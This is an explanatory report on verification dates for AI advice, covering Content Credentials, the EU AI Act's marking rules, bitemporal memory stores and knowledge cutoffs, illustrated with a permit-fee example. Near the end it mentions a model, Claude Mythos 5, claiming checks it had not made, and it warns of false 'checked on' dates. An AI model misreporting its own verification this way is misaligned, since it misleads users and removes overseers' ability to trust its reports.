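A program also cannot easily tell whether the source has changed since the retrieval date. Web servers can report when a page was last modified, but they gave no such date for about 96 percent of the outside links in the random samples. The program would have to do the missing check itself, by fetching the page again and comparing it with the claim.

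### What a Content Credential proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. Suppose that on 10 January 2025 an applicant uses a camera that follows the standard to photograph the price board in the ministry's lobby, then posts the picture to help others. The board lists the permit fee as 180 euros.

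The camera writes a **manifest**, a machine-readable record stored in the image file. A manifest contains assertions about the file, for example that a camera captured it, that someone cropped it or that an AI model generated it. If an editor builds a new picture from older ones, its manifest can include theirs, so viewers can trace the file back through its edits. An assertion isn't proof by itself, because anyone with the right software can write one.

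The camera ties the manifest to this particular picture with a **hash**, a number of fixed length (typically 256 bits) that changes if even one pixel does. It computes the hash from the original file and stores it in the manifest. Software that later receives a file computes that file's hash and compares it with the stored one. (The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a manifest can't contain its own hash.) A match shows that the file is the picture the manifest describes. But a forger who changes 180 to 130 could compute a new hash and put it in the manifest, so the hash needs protection too.

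A **signature** makes changes to the manifest detectable. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links the matching public key to a named holder. Viewing software checks the signature with the public key and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a trusted list. If both checks succeed, whoever controls the secret key signed this manifest and nobody has altered it since. The certificate usually names a camera maker, a software company or a publisher, so it may not show who took the picture.

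The date could still be wrong, because the camera's clock could be inaccurate or its owner could have set it back. The signer can therefore ask a time-stamping authority for a **trusted timestamp**. The authority receives only a hash *h*, not the picture. It adds the time *t* from its own clock and signs the pair (*h*, *t*). This proves that the signed record existed at time *t*. It also lets software accept the signature after the camera's certificate has expired, because the timestamp shows that the signature was made before then.

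A trusted timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. If someone signs a ten-year-old photograph today, it gets today's timestamp. This stops people from passing off a new file as old, but the problem with advice is usually that old information passes for new. The webmasters who faked the "last updated" dates on their health pages could make those pages look current without a false date by requesting a new timestamp every day.

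In the price board example, the fee can be wrong because nobody has updated the board since 2023, even though the manifest is accurate, the hash matches, and the signature and timestamp are valid. None of these checks compares the fee on the board with the fee the ministry charges. C2PA does not claim that they do, and its design principles leave viewers to judge whether a file's history makes its content trustworthy.

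The device's own assertions can also be false. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not captured. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued. The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera signed a false statement. An AI system that signs a stamp for a check it never made would create the same problem.

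If someone changes one digit in a document signed with Content Credentials, the hash no longer matches, whereas a digit in a Wikidata statement can change without affecting its reference. However, a credential covers a whole file and doesn't link the individual claims in it to their sources. A stamp for AI advice could combine the two approaches. The assistant's software would sign a sentence together with the source's address, a hash of the page it fetched and a trusted timestamp. The user could then be sure that the stamp existed on that date and that nobody has changed it since, and could test whether an archived copy of the page matches the one the software fetched. The stamp would not show whether anything had compared the sentence with the page, though the software's tool records might.

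Another difficulty is that most advice is plain text, so no file carries a manifest when a user copies an answer into an email. A 2025 policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, notes that no method for determining whether a text came from an AI is widely accepted. A text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, can disappear when someone paraphrases the text, and attackers can imitate it to make human writing look AI-generated.

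The memo proposes showing users where else on the web the exact words appear. For a claim that ginger is ten thousand times more effective than chemotherapy, the matches might be fact-checking sites and social media posts, which would be a useful warning. But a match doesn't show that the AI used that page, and an assistant that rephrases its source will produce no match.

### The EU's marking rules

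In that memo, provenance means evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The European Union's transparency rules also deal with this distinction. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking has to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and the duty doesn't apply where the AI just helps with standard editing. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

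Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market extra months to meet the marking duty.

A voluntary code of practice adds technical detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. The drafts, which the Commission began publishing in December 2025, call for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since metadata is easy to remove, and to offer free tools for detecting the marks. Content Credentials are one way to supply the signed metadata.

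None of this requires a source for a claim. An assistant that answers "180 euros" meets Article 50 if the user knows it is an AI and the answer carries a detectable mark where feasible. The figure can come from the ministry's page or old training text, or be made up. The closest rule to one about checking covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that an AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The publisher doesn't have to tell readers what the reviewer checked, which source they used or when they checked it.

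## Memory stores that record two times for each fact

A Wikidata editor can attach a start time to a permit fee, but the date the fee was entered appears only in the page history. A bitemporal store keeps both dates next to each fact. Developers have begun to build such stores for facts an AI assistant keeps between conversations, because a user may want to know what the permit costs now, what it cost last month, or why the assistant quoted the wrong fee.

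Database researchers worked out the idea in the 1980s. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) tried to clear up confusion over terms by distinguishing valid time (when a fact is true in the world), transaction time (when the database records it) and user-defined time. User-defined time is any other date, such as a passport's expiry date, that the database stores but doesn't use to manage its own history. In a longer paper, *Temporal Databases* (1985), they derived four types of database from these times. A static database keeps only the latest values. A rollback database adds transaction time, so it can reproduce its earlier contents, while a historical database adds valid time instead. A temporal database has both, and developers now usually call it bitemporal.

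The 2011 version of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, supports both kinds of time. Most applications still make little use of this support, according to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026).

### The permit fee in a bitemporal store

Each row in a bitemporal store has four timestamps:

- **Valid from:** when the fact begins to hold in the world.
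- **Valid to:** when it stops holding.
- **Recorded at:** when the store adds the row.
- **Superseded at:** when the store stops treating the row as current.

Each period includes its first moment and excludes its last. If one fee ends at midnight on 1 July and another begins then, only the new one applies at that moment. An open "valid to" means only that the store has no end date for the fact. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a statement about knowledge, not about the world".

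In a variant of the permit example, the 180-euro fee takes effect on 1 January 2025 and the store records it on 10 January. The ministry raises the fee to 210 euros on 1 July 2026, but the assistant's software doesn't fetch the new page until 20 July. From then on the store contains three rows.

| Row | Fee | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded at | Superseded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 euros | 1 January 2025 | open | 10 January 2025 | 20 July 2026 |
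| B | 180 euros | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | open |
| C | 210 euros | 1 July 2026 | open | 20 July 2026 | open |

Before 20 July the store had only row A, with "superseded at" still open. A query specifies a date *v* in the world and a date *s* in the store's own history, and the store returns the row for which

valid from ≤ *v* < valid to, and recorded at ≤ *s* < superseded at.

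| Asked on | Question | *v* | *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | What does the permit cost today? | 10 July | 10 July | 180 euros (A) |
| 25 July | What did the permit cost on 10 July? | 10 July | 25 July | 210 euros (C) |
| 25 July | What would the store have returned on 10 July? | 10 July | 10 July | 180 euros (A) |
| 25 July | What did the permit cost on 10 June? | 10 June | 25 July | 180 euros (B) |

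A user who paid 180 euros on 10 July and had the application sent back needs both the second and third answers. They show that the fee was already 210 euros and that the assistant correctly repeated what its store contained. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a design for a search engine with such a store, calls the store's own history "belief time" and treats it as the history to audit, because it can be used to reconstruct a past answer rather than what was true at the time.

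A store needs both times to tell a late update from an error. Suppose the fee had been 210 euros since January 2025 and the software had misread the page. On 20 July it would close row A and add a single row, 210 euros from 1 January 2025. A store with only transaction time would show the same history in both cases, 180 euros until 20 July and 210 euros afterwards. A store with only valid time would show no trace of the misreading, so nobody could find out why the assistant had answered 180. A store with both times shows a period in which 180 euros was the true fee only if the update was late. Fetching the page more often would reduce late updates, but preventing misreadings requires better page-reading software.

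However, none of the four timestamps is a verification date. If the software compares row A with the ministry's page on 5 June 2026 and finds the same fee, nothing in the row changes. A user who asks on 10 July would see a record from January 2025, although the software last checked the fee five weeks earlier. A store needs a fifth date or a log of its checks to supply verification stamps.

### How Zep closes an old fact

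Zep is a commercial memory service for AI agents. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe its engine, Graphiti, which stores people, organisations and things as the nodes of a graph and each fact as an edge between two nodes. Suppose a user writes on 20 July, "The ministry has charged 210 euros for the residence permit since 1 July." Graphiti then works as follows:

1. It stores the message unchanged, together with the time of sending.
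2. A language model reads the message and the four before it, picks out the ministry and the permit, and matches them to existing nodes.
3. The model writes the fact as a new edge and infers its start and end dates from the wording and the time of sending.
4. The model compares the new edge with similar existing edges and looks for contradictions.
5. If a contradictory edge covers an overlapping period, Graphiti sets that edge's end date to the start date of the new one, here 1 July. It also marks the old edge as expired at the current time, 20 July, as Zep explains on its blog.

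The old edge stays in the graph, with a link to the message it came from. That link could serve as a stamp's source, though Rasmussen and colleagues did not test how well this works.

Graphiti changes the end date on the old edge rather than adding a corrected copy like row B. To reconstruct the answer of 10 July, a program must therefore ignore end dates that Graphiti added after that day. Otherwise it would find that the 180-euro fee ended on 1 July and return no fee.

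The third step depends heavily on the user's wording. The model's instructions say to use the time of sending as the start date for a statement in the present tense. In an example from *Facts*, a page of Zep's documentation, "Bob works at Acme", sent on 15 May 2025, gets a start date of 15 May, while "Bob started working at Acme one week ago" gets 8 May. If the permit user had written only "The ministry charges 210 euros", the store would date the increase to 20 July and return the wrong fee for 10 July. *ElephantBroker* (2026), another memory system, makes this error by design, because it always ends the old fact when the new one enters the store. Zep's documentation also warns that its dates "do not establish that the source content or the derived fact is true".

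Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, tested its memory system on two sets of questions about long conversations. The first set covered 500 conversations of about 60 messages each. Zep answered 94.8 percent of the questions correctly, and MemGPT, an earlier memory system, answered 93.4 percent. But a model that received the whole conversation scored 94.4 percent, so this test hardly required a memory store.

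The second test, LongMemEval, used conversations of about 115,000 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71.2 percent with Zep, reading only about 1,600 tokens, and 60.2 percent when it read the full conversation. On questions about facts that had changed, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2 to 83.3 percent but lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini's from 76.9 to 74.4. Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble understanding the dates. They scored only the final answers, so the results don't show how often Graphiti closed the right edge, or whether the gains came from the dates or from the much shorter text. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists newer systems, including A-TMA, which comes with separate tests for storing, searching and answering that would help to locate such errors.

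### MemStrata's fixed rule

In Zep, a language model decides whether two facts contradict each other. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, argues that a fixed rule should do this, and that measures of similarity can't. In a sample of 98 pairs of statements, contradictions had an average similarity to the original of 0.812, and restatements had 0.800. For example, "The permit costs 210 euros" contradicts "The permit costs 180 euros" but differs from it by only one number, while "Applicants pay a fee of 180 euros" restates it in mostly different words. A program that treats very similar sentences as repetitions will therefore miss many updates.

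In Yadav's own system, MemStrata, a language model turns each statement into a triple, such as (the residence permit fee, is, 210 euros). Ordinary code then compares the triple with the store's active facts. If an active fact has the same subject and relation but a different last element, the code closes the old row and links it to the new one. If all three elements match, the code treats the statement as a repetition, and if no active fact has that subject and relation, it treats the statement as new. Searches return only active facts, so the answering model isn't given the 180-euro fee, though it may have learned it in training.

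Yadav tested this on 90 pairs of statements about software, in four sets. The two statements in a pair were identical except for the value, such as a timeout setting that changes from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, and only their order of arrival showed which was current. The table gives the range across the four sets.

| Result | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the model could decline to answer | 20–43% | 95–100% |
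| Correct, when it had to answer | 63–85% | 93–100% |
| Gave the old value, when it had to answer | 15–40% | 0–3% |

When Yadav switched off only MemStrata's replacement rule, average accuracy in the first condition fell from 99 to 33 percent, so the rule clearly caused the improvement. But the comparison with ordinary retrieval favours the rule, because ordinary retrieval gave the model both values without showing which came later. Retrieval that printed a date next to each value would be a fairer comparison. In an earlier version of the test, the old statements were labelled "[OUTDATED]", and removing the label lowered one retrieval system's score by 14 points, so models evidently do use such labels.

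MemStrata did worse on free prose. It extracted matching triples from only 44 percent of those pairs and scored 62 percent, compared with 74 percent for a retrieval system that used a language model to re-sort its search results. Yadav considered this test flawed and left it out of the main results, but users of an advice service mostly write free prose.

The rule also treats the order of arrival as the order of events. If the assistant reads a 2024 price list on 25 July, the old fee will replace the 210 euros. MemStrata keeps the closed rows so that it can answer questions about the past, but Yadav has not yet tested it on such questions.

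A replacement rule also has to distinguish facts that contradict each other from facts that can both be true. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a memory system that filed a user's permanent allergy under their current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold.

### How EA-Graph detects a changed source

Zep and MemStrata correct an old fact only when a new statement arrives. If nobody mentions the increase to 210 euros, the 180-euro row stays open indefinitely. *EA-Graph* checks the source instead. When someone verifies a claim, the system stores a hash of the exact passage that supports it. Later, the system hashes the passage again and marks the claim as stale if the two hashes differ.

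The claim's evidence grade stays the same because it describes the original check. If a script copied the 180 euros directly from the ministry's fee table, the claim is proven, and it stays proven but becomes stale once the ministry edits the table. If a language model worked out the fee from two other charges on the page, the claim is only partial, though it stays fresh as long as those charges don't change. The remaining grade, unknown, is for a suspected link without evidence. With a single confidence score, the stale proven claim and the fresh partial claim might look the same, even though someone needs to recheck the page for the first and confirm the inference for the second.

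This could keep a verification stamp up to date without a model rereading the source. The software could hash the fee cell every night and print "checked on 10 January 2025, source unchanged on 9 July 2026". It has to hash the cell rather than the whole page, because a change to the ministry's opening hours would otherwise make the fee look out of date. In *EA-Graph*'s test programs, comparing whole files marked about 88 of 96 verified behaviours as doubtful when the changes had affected only about 17.

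A hash of the cell still gives false alarms, for instance if the ministry rewrites "180 euros" as "€180". It also misses changes elsewhere on the page, such as a new footnote that limits the fee to students. Missed changes are worse than false alarms because the claim still looks current.

If the passage has changed and the new text isn't available, perhaps because the ministry has moved it behind a login, the claim becomes unprovable. The system keeps the last verified value and reports that it can't determine whether the value is still correct.

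The test of *EA-Graph* covered 42 sessions in which an AI agent maintained one of seven generated software projects. The agent received an updated reference version, with some content withheld and no record of the changes, and had to classify 96 earlier claims as unaffected, affected or unprovable. It had *EA-Graph*'s records in a third of the sessions, prose notes naming what someone had checked and where in another third, and no notes in the rest. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an agent finds the claims that no longer stand without flagging others.

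| Median score | *EA-Graph* | Prose notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller model) | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (stronger model) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

Haiku did better with *EA-Graph* than with either alternative in all seven projects. Its one low score with *EA-Graph*, 0.364, came from a session in which the store returned the right list but the agent reconsidered and rejected most of it. Sonnet did so well without help that the test couldn't show a benefit. Sonnet often worked out the earlier state of the reference from the code it was maintaining.

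The prose notes helped Haiku no more than having no notes. They resemble a stamp that links to a page without keeping any of its text. The permit fee is easier to check with such a stamp, because the claim itself contains the figure to compare with the page. A claim like "you qualify for the reduced fee" depends on several conditions on the page, so its stamp would have to keep the relevant text or a hash of it.

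The experiment tested only half of the design because every claim in it was stored as proven. There is no evidence yet on whether the grades "partial" and "unknown" help.

### What the answering model sees

Even when a store's dates are all correct, showing a model several dated versions of a fact may be a mistake. Spencer generated fictional users whose facts had known start and end dates, had a language model write chats and emails from those facts, and questioned several memory systems about them. On questions about earlier values, dated versions led to 72 correct answers out of 81, and history written as prose led to 79.

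For the permit, dated versions would be two entries, "180 euros (1 January 2025 to 1 July 2026)" and "210 euros (1 July 2026 to present)". The prose version would be one entry, "The permit costs 210 euros; until 1 July 2026 it cost 180." Spencer's explanation is that a list of superseded versions shows the answering model outdated values again. That can't be the full explanation, because the right answer to these questions was an old value, and the prose contained it too. Perhaps the model is worse at picking the right value from a list than from a sentence that states how the values are related.

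The difference of seven answers comes from 27 questions, each asked three times of one answering model. Spencer compared complete systems that differed in more than format, and also distributes a memory library that writes history as prose. Even if the result holds up, it is not a reason to avoid storing four timestamps, because software can write the prose sentence from rows B and C.

The test *StaleBench* (November 2026) also found that the way search results are presented affects the accuracy of a model's answers. Ranking results by date usually puts the current value first, except for the facts that change most often, but it leaves contradictory older values further down. Two setups returned the same first result for every question, yet the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the model saw no dates. The loss of accuracy depended on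 the order of the entries and on whether the year was visible.

The wording of a question can also cause a memory system to retrieve an old fact. *STALE* (2026) describes a user who moved from Seattle to Austin and then asked about local services in Seattle. The memory system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth. Similarly, if a user asks "Where do I pay the 180 euros?", the system could retrieve the old fee.

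Searching by date can make results worse. Niksarli and Baheti compared an ordinary search with one limited to facts valid on a given date. On eight questions about time, the ordinary search found the answer to five and the dated search to three. The dated search first collected 100 similar entries, including old versions, and only then removed those from the wrong period. By then, the right entry had sometimes dropped out of the top ten. Eight questions are too few to establish a rate, but the fault is easy to understand and fix.

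Spencer also cites very low scores for deployed systems on fact updates. Mem0, a widely used memory service, scored 18.0 out of 100 and Zep scored 7.0 on FactConsolidation, a test that *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced. According to *MoM* (2026), the test is a list of up to 18,332 numbered facts. Later entries overwrite more than half of the facts, and the entry with the highest number counts as current. Zep infers dates from conversations, but a numbered list has no dates, which may partly explain why Zep did so much worse on this test than on the changed facts in LongMemEval.

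Choosing the current value seems to be harder than finding it. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that one system's top ten results included the right value for all 200 questions that needed a single fact, though the scoring ignored whether the old value was there too. It also reports that another team gained 10.8 points by always taking the highest-numbered fact instead of letting a language model resolve the conflict.

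Dates don't help if the system copied the fact badly. Spencer compared the facts stored in two of the systems with the originals. The better system had stored 84.5 percent correctly, and the other 74.6 percent. Questions about distorted or missing facts failed 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for other questions.

The source can get lost in the same step. Spencer planted a false or manipulative claim in the emails of each of 14 users. When the store recorded each claim with the person who made it, the assistant never asserted the claim in three attempts per user. Two stores that condensed the emails into plain statements each failed on two of the 14. That difference is too small to rank the systems, but the permit fee could lose its source in the same way. If a forum post puts the fee at 150 euros and the store keeps only the figure and its four timestamps, nobody can later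 tell that the figure didn't come from the ministry.

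## Knowledge cutoffs and claims made from memory

An assistant without a search tool or an external memory store can only recall facts from training, which doesn't attach a date to each one. Suppose a user asks on 10 July 2026 for the permit fee, and the model recalls 180 euros. Like any recalled claim, the figure has no verification date. The model may also recall a valid time, such as "since January 2024", but that is a second claim from memory and could be wrong too. The only date that applies to every recalled claim is the knowledge cutoff, which is the latest possible date of the text the model learned from. The text containing the fee could be a month older than the cutoff or ten years older.

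### The cutoffs developers publish

Anthropic distinguishes two dates. The training data cutoff is the date when the data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable".

A model's reliable knowledge can end months before its training data does. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, the specification page for a small model released in October 2025, lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the public web pages in the training data ran only to February 2025, which may explain the gap. The later material presumably came from elsewhere, such as private data from other companies.

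A ministry's fee page is a public web page, so February 2025 is the date that matters for the permit. But Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only July 2025. Haiku 4.5 was still Anthropic's current small model in July 2026, and a user who relied on the help page then would have thought its knowledge was twelve months old instead of seventeen. A fact that changes once every five years on average has an 82 percent chance of still holding after twelve months and a 75 percent chance after seventeen. For a fact that changes once a year on average, the chances are 37 and 24 percent. Even the lower figures are right only if the model learned the fee as it stood in February 2025.

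For Anthropic's newer models, the two dates are the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both, five months before the model's release on 9 June. Fable 5.1, released in September, has June 2026 for both. In November, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four current models.

OpenAI publishes a single knowledge cutoff for each model, specified to the day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Models* listed 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 1 June 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra. By early December, OpenAI's *Compare models* showed 18 May and 1 June for its two latest models. Google's *Gemini models* showed a longer gap between cutoff and last update for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a cutoff of January 2025 and was last updated in November 2025.

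A knowledge cutoff given to the day looks more exact than it is. A model with a cutoff of 30 April may not recall a fee announced on 29 April, and what it recalls of an older page may come from an outdated version.

### Effective cutoffs

The second problem was the subject of a study of the open models of 2021 to 2024. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they showed each model many dated versions of the same pages and measured its perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens,

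perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

As an invented example, a fee page contains only the sentence "The permit costs 150 euros". Only the number changes between versions, rising to 180 in the 2024 version and 210 in the 2026 version. We assume that each word is one token and that the model gives each of the four unchanging words a probability of 1/2.

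| Version | Probability of the number | Perplexity | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: 150 euros | 1/2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2024: 180 euros | 1/4 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 2026: 210 euros | 1/32 | 3.48 | 1 |

For the 2024 version, the five probabilities multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the fifth root of 64, or 2.30. Perplexity is lowest for the 2022 version, so the effective cutoff for this page is 2022. The developer may have truthfully stated a cutoff of June 2025, and the training data may even contain the 2024 version. If ten forums had copied the old page and nobody had copied the new one, the model would still assign 150 the higher probability.

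One page is not enough evidence, because a version may be easier to predict just because its text is plainer. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, with one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme values in each month and averaged the rest. The results stayed consistent with fewer pages, but became erratic at 50.

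Several models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched the Wikipedia versions of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for near-copies of the pages and assigned each to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this older text came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a crawl made in 2023 also collects pages unchanged since 2016, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The data therefore contained many copies of old versions but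 usually only one official 2023 copy.

The Pile allowed a check on this explanation because its makers had deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Pythia's developers removed duplicates, including the extra Wikipedia copies, from the training data for one variant of the model, that variant's effective cutoff was earlier.

For New York Times articles, however, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones, with perplexity rising in early 2020, when the data ended. A newspaper publishes an article once and then writes new ones, whereas a Wikipedia page keeps its title while its text changes. Fee pages, tax rules and dosage tables are more like Wikipedia pages, so advice about them may rest on versions older than the model's stated cutoff suggests.

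No one outside the companies that make the newest models knows whether they have the same problem. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute behind the open model OLMo, quotes Marone as saying that the team also ran its method on closed models but could not confirm the results without the models' training data. Developers have had two years to weight recent pages more heavily, and some may have done so.

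### Whether a model knows the current year

A model that misjudged the current date would also misjudge the age of the information it recalls. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year models treat as the current one.

One probe uses grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. "Was" or "were" treats the year as past, while "is", "are" or "will" treats it as present or future. They moved through the years, and the first one for which the past tense lost its lead counted as the model's current year. They ran this on 13 base models, meaning models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and also on a version of the prompt that included the month. For comparison they listed the Wikipedia version with the lowest perplexity, using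 the method from *Dated Data*. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Training data cutoff | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year from verb tense | Month from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |

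Across 13 models, the year estimated from verb tense differed from the training cutoff by an average of 10 months. The estimate was correct for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for two. Including the month reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, whose estimate was 61 months off. The estimates for the other twelve models were off by a little under five months on average.

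The Wikipedia dates were off by 2.71 years on average. Van Adrichem and colleagues count this as a weakness of the older method, which is fair if the aim is to find when the training data ends. But Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of a page a model had absorbed, and for that purpose the table is worrying. OLMo2-1B's grammar dates to 2023, but its knowledge of much-edited Wikipedia pages dates to 2018, and users can't tell this from its stated cutoff.

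The other probe is a question about the current year, worded ten ways. Before instruction training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After it, the model answered 2023 every time. To see where that answer came from, the researchers added 200 to the years in the instruction data and trained the model again. It then gave the year as 2223. So a model's answer about its place in time can depend on a fairly small set of examples from late in training. A label that displays a cutoff should therefore take it from the developer's records, not from the model's answer.

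Models told the current year repeat it more reliably than they adjust their verb tense to match. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with a stated year in its instructions was tested with every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, it gave the stated one in 94.6 percent of the 351 cases, but its verb tense shifted to match in only 1.7 percent. Without this training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, repeated the stated year every time, but its verb tense matched in only 53 percent of cases, the best tense result of any model tested.

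An assistant whose software supplies today's date can report that date and work out that, on 10 July, a January 2026 cutoff is more than five months old. This is useful for labelling a fee recalled from memory, but it doesn't make the fee any more current.

### Superseded answers that models still confirm

Perhaps a model that can't date what it recalls could still detect that 180 euros is out of date by rechecking the claim. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested what happens inside a model when a fact changes in *The Future of Facts*. Nobody can tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so they invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six fields such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

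Researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight open models on them, two sizes from each of four model families. The test questions never appeared in training. A model had to produce the answer ("What is the cure?"), confirm it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?") and reject a wrong one. In every family, models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce it faded faster than the ability to confirm it.

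Reliable knowledge can also end before the training data does, because a recent change appears on only a few pages at first. If the training data ends within weeks of a fee change, for example, it may include the new fee too rarely for the model to learn it, and the model will then give the old fee.

Davidson and colleagues updated facts that models had already learned by training them further on the same paraphrases, with a new answer in place of the old. When asked for the answer, the models then gave the new one and almost never the old, but they accepted both when asked to confirm them. In the permit example, such a model would answer "210 euros" to an open question, and "yes" to both "Is it 210?" and "Is it 180?"

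This happened because the new sentences contained the new answer, but none of them stated that the old one had become wrong. Real updates usually omit this too. When a ministry raises a fee from 180 to 210 euros, it lists the new fee on its page but seldom adds that the old one no longer applies.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song had held a given rank in a given week, and the correct answer was no. The models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held that rank a week earlier or later. This difference shrank as the gap grew from one week towards five.

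This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. If the errors were old values left over after an update, they should come from past weeks. GPT 5.4's errors did lean towards past weeks, but Gemini 3 Flash's came from past and future weeks about equally often, which simple confusion between neighbouring weeks would explain just as well. On either explanation, the model remembers the song and the rank more reliably than the date that connects them, and a stamp depends on that date.

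The controlled experiment is limited because Davidson and colleagues added the facts late in training, in short clean sentences, to models of at most 14 billion parameters. When a commercial model's training data includes thousands of pages about a famous change, such as a new head of government, many of them will state that the old answer no longer holds. The data will include much less text of this kind about residence permit fees.

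### Why a recheck from memory has no date

Suppose the assistant answers "180 euros", and the user or the software then asks it to check. Without a search tool, the model runs the same weights again. If the ministry changed the fee after the cutoff, the weights are the same as they would have been without the change, so

P("yes, 180" | fee changed) = P("yes, 180" | fee unchanged).

If the model is equally likely to give an answer whether or not the fee has changed since the cutoff, that answer is not evidence about whether it has changed, unless the ministry announced the change before the cutoff. The training data could include changes made before the cutoff, but the update experiment shows that the model may still confirm the old fee.

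A model can catch some slips by checking an answer against its memory a second time. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time for basketball games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. An assistant that tests its own draft this way may well give fewer wrong answers, but the test only shows the user that the answer is consistent with the model's memory.

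Longer reasoning left accuracy about the same and made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Asking a different company's model is a better test, but the models' errors are not independent. On stock market prices, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 percent of the time, they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

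If an assistant relies only on its weights on 10 July 2026 and writes "checked on 10 July 2026", the verification date is false, even if the assistant reasoned carefully and the fee is right. Claude Mythos 5 is a documented case of a model claiming checks it had not made.

### What a label for recalled claims could contain

The blog proposal on tianpan.co would mark recalled claims "from training data" and add the reported cutoff. That is honest as long as nobody reads the cutoff as the date of the fact. "180 euros as of January 2026" fails this test, because it asserts that the fee applied in January 2026, and the model may have the number from a page written in 2019. A more careful label for an answer from Claude Fable 5 might read:

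> The fee of 180 euros, apparently from 2024, comes from the model's memory, and the model opened no source to check it. The model's reliable knowledge ends in January 2026, but the remembered fee may be older. Fees like this change often, so it's worth checking the ministry's fee page before paying.

The software can supply the label's opening words, since it records whether the model requested any pages in the conversation. It can also insert the cutoff, using the reliable knowledge date where the developer publishes one. The model supplies only the year 2024, which is worded as a recollection. For the boiling point of water, the label could be shortened to "from memory" or omitted.

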